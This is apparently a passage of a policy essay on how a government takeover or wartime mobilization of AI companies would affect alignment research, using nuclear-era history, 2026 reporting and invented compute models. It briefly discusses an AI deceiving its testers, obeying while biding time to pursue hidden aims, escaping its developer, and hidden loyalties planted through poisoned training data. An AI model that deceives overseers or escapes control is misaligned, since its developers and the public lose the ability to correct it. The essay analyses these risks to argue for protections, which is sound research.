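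Groves did not exclude foreigners either. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, was a German refugee who had become an American citizen only in 1941. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team in Chicago produced the first nuclear chain reaction in 1942. About two dozen scientists came to Los Alamos from Britain, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, spied for the Soviet Union. A rule against foreign-born staff would have kept out Fuchs, Bethe and Fermi, but not Theodore Hall or David Greenglass, who were born in New York and also passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

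In one respect, the comparison makes a takeover look easier than it would be. Groves built a new laboratory with volunteers who feared a German bomb, and he didn't have to seize one from people who had chosen to work somewhere else. Joseph Rotblat resigned when it became clear late in 1944 that there was no German bomb to fear, and he seems to have been the only scientist there to leave for reasons of conscience. A government that took over an AI company during a real emergency might find its researchers just as willing, but it probably wouldn't if it acted over a contract dispute.

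The United States still owned its atomic bomb designs, factories and plutonium after World War II, but it lost many of the people who had worked with them, a warning that a government can keep a project's assets without keeping its teams. Oppenheimer and many other senior scientists went back to universities. In April 1947, when civilian officials reported to President Truman on the country's small stock of bombs, none was assembled. The civilian assembly teams had broken up, and the army had not finished training replacements.

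Exclusion also grew after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. In 1954 Oppenheimer lost his security clearance, and the charges against him included his opposition to developing the hydrogen bomb. A clearance system can therefore remove a person who gives unwelcome technical advice without anyone having to show that the advice was wrong. An alignment researcher who told a government project to delay its next training run would face a similar risk.

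### What new managers would want

Alignment teams have also lost support under private managers. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had been struggling to get computing power. He joined Anthropic, a competitor, within weeks, but in a country with a single national project he would have had nowhere comparable to go.

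Government managers would favour work whose results they can easily see. As jhallard notes, officials can see benchmark scores, audit trails and a willingness to agree to terms, but they struggle to see whether a lab is making progress on the problems that matter. An alignment team reporting to them would drift towards tests with clear scores, such as how often a model resists a jailbreak. Slow work on whether a model is deceiving its testers would be hard to defend when budgets are set.

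The government also makes poor use of the experts it has. Ball, quoted by thezvi, says the Commerce Department's AI testing body was under a stop-work order for most of the June episode, when its advice would have been most useful.

Alignment teams would publish less under almost any version of a state project, and so would lose outside criticism. A classified project could replace some of that criticism by bringing in reviewers with clearances, as the nuclear weapons laboratories do. But a few approved reviewers could not fully replace thousands of readers, and they would depend on the government for their access.

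### One project or several

A merger would change alignment research even if every member of the old teams stayed. Researchers who now hide results from one another could share them, and they could all study the strongest model. Forethought accepts that a single Western project would race less against other Western companies, but it thinks regulation could achieve some of that without a merger. Competition can also promote safety, when companies look for flaws in each other's systems or publish safety research to seem responsible.

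Forethought finds the effect on security just as unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more tempting target. If it grew large enough, it would have more staff and buildings to secure than the companies it replaced. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power, but it is far more confident that nobody should be sure merging is good.

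Whether a single project would be safer than several companies depends largely on whether one failure is enough to cause a disaster or one success is enough to prevent it. Suppose that each of four companies has an independent 10% chance of losing control of a dangerous system. The chance that at least one of them does is 34%, so a single project that was as careful as any one company would be much safer. Now suppose that all four use a training method with a hidden flaw, and that each alignment team has an independent 40% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one team finds it is 87%, and all four companies benefit if the teams share what they find. To match that, a merged team would need to be more than twice as likely to find the flaw as any one of the original four. Real companies use similar methods and hire from the same small group of people, so their mistakes are not independent,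 and both advantages are smaller than these figures suggest.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues imagine a forced consolidation in *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario about a leading AI company called OpenBrain. As the government tightens security there, the company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners and some people sympathetic to AI safety, fearing that the latter might become whistleblowers. The story has two endings. In one, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the trailing companies' most advanced projects and move most of their chips to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Outside alignment researchers join, help discover that the company's best model has been deceiving everyone, and have time to build a safer one. In the other, the committee in charge continues despite the warning signs, and AI eventually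 kills nearly everybody.

In the scenario, consolidation gives the project time, and the outcome depends on whether a few people on one committee decide to use it. Even in the happier ending, those people end up with enormous power over everyone else. The scenario isn't evidence that consolidation works.

In 1952 the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California. The two laboratories have competed ever since and have come to review each other's designs. Both belong to the government and work in secret, so state control doesn't have to mean a single team with no rival to check its work.

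### Terms that would protect the work

A government that wanted alignment research to survive a takeover should start by letting existing staff, including foreigners, keep their current access while officials investigate them. It could closely monitor anyone able to copy the weights. Just Security proposes matching the scrutiny to the harm a person could do. Most employees would need only basic checks, those who use unreleased models would face questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who could move weights or disable safeguards would face the strictest review. Some Chinese citizens might still have to stay out of tests designed to produce weapons information, but they could work on the rest of the research.

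Officials would have to help vet staff. California law can require an employer to show a job candidate the results of an outside investigation, which is awkward if the results concern a foreign intelligence service. A presidential memorandum in early June lists personnel vetting among the help that agencies may give AI companies, so the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation.

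Researchers should also keep a civilian employer, as they did at Los Alamos. A contract could name the alignment team's leaders, guarantee the team a minimum share of computing power and require the project to report each month how much the team received. OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team had no such enforcement. A guarantee would do little good if the government could suspend it by declaring an emergency, so changing it should require the consent of a body outside the project, such as a congressional committee.

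A second alignment team, with its own managers and full access to the models, should check the first. Its members would need a protected way to warn Congress, and an independent panel should hear any case where a researcher loses a clearance soon after raising a safety concern. The project could publish alignment methods by default, so that officials would have to justify each exception instead of researchers having to justify publication. Some methods would still have to stay secret because they also make models more capable.

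A takeover should also have an end date. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that because the first AGI project could turn into a world government, an explicitly interim arrangement is more desirable, preferably one run by several democracies. With an expiry date, the government would have to ask Congress for permission to continue. Researchers who would refuse to join a permanent military programme might also be persuaded to stay through an emergency.

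Officials in a hurry will resist most of these terms, and some of the terms have drawbacks. Letting foreign staff keep working during an investigation gives any spy among them more time, and a second team uses chips that the first one wants. But researchers have more bargaining power now than they are likely to have later. An AI company today would struggle if its alignment team walked out. Once AI systems can do most of the team's work, a government will have much less reason to bargain with the researchers.

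## Whether a crisis would turn AI research labour to military and cyber work

A government can move AI agents from alignment research to finding flaws in enemy software much more easily than it can move human researchers, who may need months of training and can refuse. An operator can stop the agents' alignment experiments and have copies of the same model working on the new task, on the same chips, within hours. OpenAI's quick reuse of the chips left idle by its Astra restriction is a small example. Whoever controls the computing power can therefore set the research agenda, even if everyone on the alignment team stays.

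Cyber work is probably the most likely to compete for this labour, because it needs many of the same skills. Alignment experiments and the search for software flaws both involve a lot of writing code, running it and working out why it behaved unexpectedly.

Secrecy slows the move from AI research to classified military and cyber work. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, explains that classified clouds are physically separate from commercial ones, and that companies cannot quickly convert ordinary data centres to secret work. Agencies could do some of the work on unclassified networks, but former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets. In a crisis, a company could lend its alignment team's chips to the repair of hospital software almost at once, but would need much longer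 to arrange to use them for planning a secret attack.

### What the agencies wanted in 2026

The National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, called the company a supply-chain risk. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the White House chief of staff authorised this to work around a chip shortage. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed an Nvidia chip that was scarce in the classified clouds, but Mythos could also run on older chips.

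Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a Financial Times report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. The Cairo Review describes the task as finding weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably for later attacks. It is unclear whether the model has been used in a live attack.

The NSA also used Mythos for defence. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that the model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official later said that Warner had misunderstood, and that the agency's testers had been using Mythos to look for security flaws in its internal networks. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports both accounts. Parts of the agency then lost access to the model because of the government's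 June export order.

Other officials wanted national security agencies to use more AI, and sooner. Sutton (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in April that it was imperative to give frontier AI to the military's "cyber warriors". In June Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum directing national security agencies to speed up their use of AI. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that by August a senior NSA official wanted access to "all" AI models.

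Armed forces are using AI in combat as well. Maven, a system for helping military staff choose targets, helped them strike more than 1,000 in 24 hours during the war with Iran, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon was adding large language models to Maven and similar systems, but as of May it had not explained exactly how it used AI to find targets in Iran.

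The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to put its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass new ones in time. Much of the command's money will presumably go on hardware, but drones that navigate and pick out targets by themselves also need software, which AI agents could write.

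Demand for cyber work will probably grow fastest, because the models have improved at it so quickly. In December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a well-defended simulated network without human help. The British testers had not planted a way in, and an earlier OpenAI model had failed every time. Because the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the result is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do, but better evidence of what a government could do, since it might obtain a model without those safeguards.

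Nearly all this evidence is about agencies that want to use finished models. There is no public sign that any of them has made a company move chips away from alignment research. Officials could start doing so in a crisis, and priority orders under the Defense Production Act might give them a legal way to do it.

### How much computing power is at stake

In Anthropic's July sample, about 6% of the company's research computing went to safety. This is one of the few published figures for alignment's share. The leading American companies do not appear to publish the share that serves government contracts, so outsiders could not easily tell whether government work was displacing alignment research.

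Judging roughly by spending, intelligence agencies are modest buyers of chips in peacetime. The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to get spy agencies the chips they lacked, though Congress still had to agree. That is about 4% of the $220 billion Amazon alone planned to spend in 2026.

Alignment research also uses too few chips for a government to gain much by taking them. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips to serve customers and 40% for research, and alignment gets a tenth of the research chips, or 4% of the total. If a government suddenly needed 20% of the company's chips, shutting down alignment research would supply only a fifth of them. The government would do better to take a third of the chips that serve customers, which would supply the full 20%.

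The company might disagree, because customers pay and capability research promises future revenue. Managers told to find chips quickly might therefore offer the ones used for alignment research first. They would have few spare chips to offer instead. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was already having outages and rationing Claude at busy times.

### What wartime mobilization did to research

In June 1941 President Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) to direct American science towards the war. Its head, the engineer Vannevar Bush, worked mainly through contracts with universities and companies. OSRD's committees took requests from the army and navy and could also start projects that neither had asked for. They favoured work that could make a difference before the war ended.

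Projects that met this test grew much larger. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which developed radar, grew from a few dozen people in late 1940 to nearly 4,000 by 1945. OSRD's medical committee also helped to organise the development of penicillin, which Alexander Fleming had discovered in 1928 but nobody had made in quantity. The committee did so because wounded soldiers needed the drug, and civilians soon got it as well.

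Projects that needed longer to produce results did badly. The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener had a small contract to predict the paths of aircraft so that gunners could hit them. His method was only slightly better than a much simpler one, and nobody could have built it in time to matter, so the project ended by early 1943. His mathematics later became a foundation of signal processing. At Iowa State College, John Atanasoff had nearly finished one of the first electronic computers when he left for a navy laboratory in 1942. Nobody completed it, and the college eventually took it apart.

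The atomic bomb project was almost shelved too. In 1941 James Conant, Bush's deputy, was inclined to postpone uranium research until after the war because he doubted it would produce a weapon in time. That summer a British report concluded that a bomb was feasible within a few years, and both men came to support the work.

A wartime committee might fund some alignment research and pass over the rest. Work that stops an agent from deleting the wrong files has an obvious use on a battlefield, and the committee would probably fund it as readily as penicillin. Research on how to trust a system cleverer than its testers looks more like Wiener's. Its supporters would need to persuade officials, as the British report did for uranium, that the danger could arrive before the crisis was over.

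Mobilizing AI labour should do less lasting damage than mobilizing people. In 1945 Bush warned that the war had left the country short of about 150,000 science and technology graduates, a loss that would take years to repair. AI agents could return to alignment research as quickly as they left it. But the crisis might last for most of the time available for that research. If alignment's share in the invented baseline fell from 10% to 2% for nine months of the year and then recovered, the year's total would fall from 60,000 useful hours to 24,000.

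### When cyber defence protects the window

Some of the diverted labour would still help alignment indirectly, by making it harder for a rival to steal a company's best model and shorten the time available for alignment research. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, notes that NSPM-11 also directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. AI agents that find and fix security holes in a company's network help protect its models in this way.

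Whether defence is worth the labour it takes depends on which projects give up that labour. Suppose there is an even chance that theft cuts the baseline window from 12 months to six. The window then lasts nine months on average, long enough for 45,000 useful alignment hours. Suppose also that spending 5% of the company's AI labour on defence cuts the chance of theft to 10%, which raises the average to 11.4 months. If every project gives up labour in proportion, alignment's share falls only from 10% to 9.5%, and its total rises to about 54,000 hours. If alignment gives up the whole 5%, its share falls to 5% and its total drops to 28,500 hours.

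The other difficulty is that defence and attack start with the same discovery. When an AI agent finds a flaw in widely used software, the NSA can either tell the maker, who fixes it for everyone, including AI companies, or keep the flaw secret for its own use and leave everyone exposed. The agency is responsible for both defence and attack, and attack may look more urgent in a crisis.

Offensive work can also make AI dangerous sooner. A model that can break into a defended network unaided has much of the skill it would need to escape from its developer and spread to other computers. If a company spends months training models to get better at breaking into networks undetected, it may shorten the time available for AI-assisted alignment research. Patching software has the opposite effect because it makes networks harder to break into.

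### Reliability under orders

Military officers have good reasons to want trustworthy AI, because a commander cannot use a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle or a cyber agent that enters a neutral country's power grid. Assurance is one of the four parts of the memorandum's framework, and Crowell & Moring expects all four to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). Companies would then be paid to use AI labour to show that their systems work as promised.

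The armed forces would be buying reliability under orders, meaning a system that consistently does what an authorised person tells it to do, within set limits. Alignment in the wider sense also requires the system to keep pursuing the aims its developers intend when nobody is checking, in situations nobody tested, and after it has become capable enough to deceive its testers.

An AI waiting for a better opportunity to act on its own aims could search foreign networks for a year and obey every instruction, because disobeying early would only get it shut down. More tests of obedience would not distinguish it from a model without such aims. Researchers would need some way to tell *why* the model obeys, perhaps by examining its internal workings.

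The Pentagon might pay for methods of detecting hidden behaviour in a model. In its dispute with Anthropic, it argued that a company could build hidden refusals into a model. It should worry even more about a foreign agency tampering with training data to give a model a hidden loyalty. A method that could find either would also help researchers find aims that a model had picked up by accident. This is the best reason to think military money could advance alignment more broadly, although the military might classify the method and keep it from other companies.

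In other cases the two goals conflict. A well-aligned model might refuse a lawful order because carrying it out would defeat what its developers intended, and a military customer could consider that a fault. According to Crowell & Moring, NSPM-11 directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. A company that depended on those agreements would have a reason to treat alignment as obedience alone.

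### Whether new chips would make up the loss

A crisis could also bring more computing power. Besides the $9 billion request, the administration was moving $800 million to buy capacity sooner. Private suppliers were expanding too. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes one new service, and *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reports that Amazon offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits.

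OpenAI wants the government to go further. In a May letter to congressional leaders, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), asked for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, power and technicians, which he compared to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this, since the government would need models to run on the chips. Lehane does not ask for any of the capacity to go to alignment research, and researchers without security clearance probably could not use it anyway. But a government with plenty of its own chips would have less reason to take a company's.

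Total computing power would have to grow a great deal to make up for a serious fall in alignment's share. If the share dropped from 10% to 2%, the total would have to rise fivefold for alignment to keep the same amount. That would take about two years and four months even if computing power doubled every year, but the share could fall in an afternoon. Lehane himself points out that models improve within months while new computing capacity takes much longer.

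A fivefold increase might still not be enough, because capability researchers would also get more chips. The calculation above fixes the length of the window, but the table assumes that dangerous AI arrives after a fixed amount of capability research, which takes 12 months in the baseline. As before, half of the alignment work is usable and all the numbers are invented.

| Case | Monthly AI hours | Alignment | Capability | Military and cyber | Months until dangerous AI | Useful alignment hours |
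|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100,000 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 12 | 60,000 |
| Mobilization, same chips | 100,000 | 2% | 50% | 48% | 21.6 | 21,600 |
| Mobilization, five times the chips | 500,000 | 2% | 50% | 48% | 4.3 | 21,600 |
| Mobilization that cuts both equally | 100,000 | 2% | 18% | 80% | 60 | 60,000 |

On this assumption, extra chips add no useful alignment hours. They speed up alignment and capability research together, so the same alignment work is done in much less time. The total depends on how many hours alignment gets for each hour of capability research. In the last row, military work takes four fifths of the labour from both, which slows alignment research but doesn't reduce its total useful hours.

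That row is too hopeful as a forecast. A rival that had not mobilized could reach dangerous AI long before the 60 months were up, and some military work, especially training models to hack, would itself bring the danger closer. But the row does suggest a better safeguard than promising 10% of the chips to alignment research, since a government could override that promise in an emergency by citing the war. A company could instead commit to at least one hour of alignment research for every nine of capability research. Officials could then take as much computing power as the crisis required, as long as they kept to that ratio.
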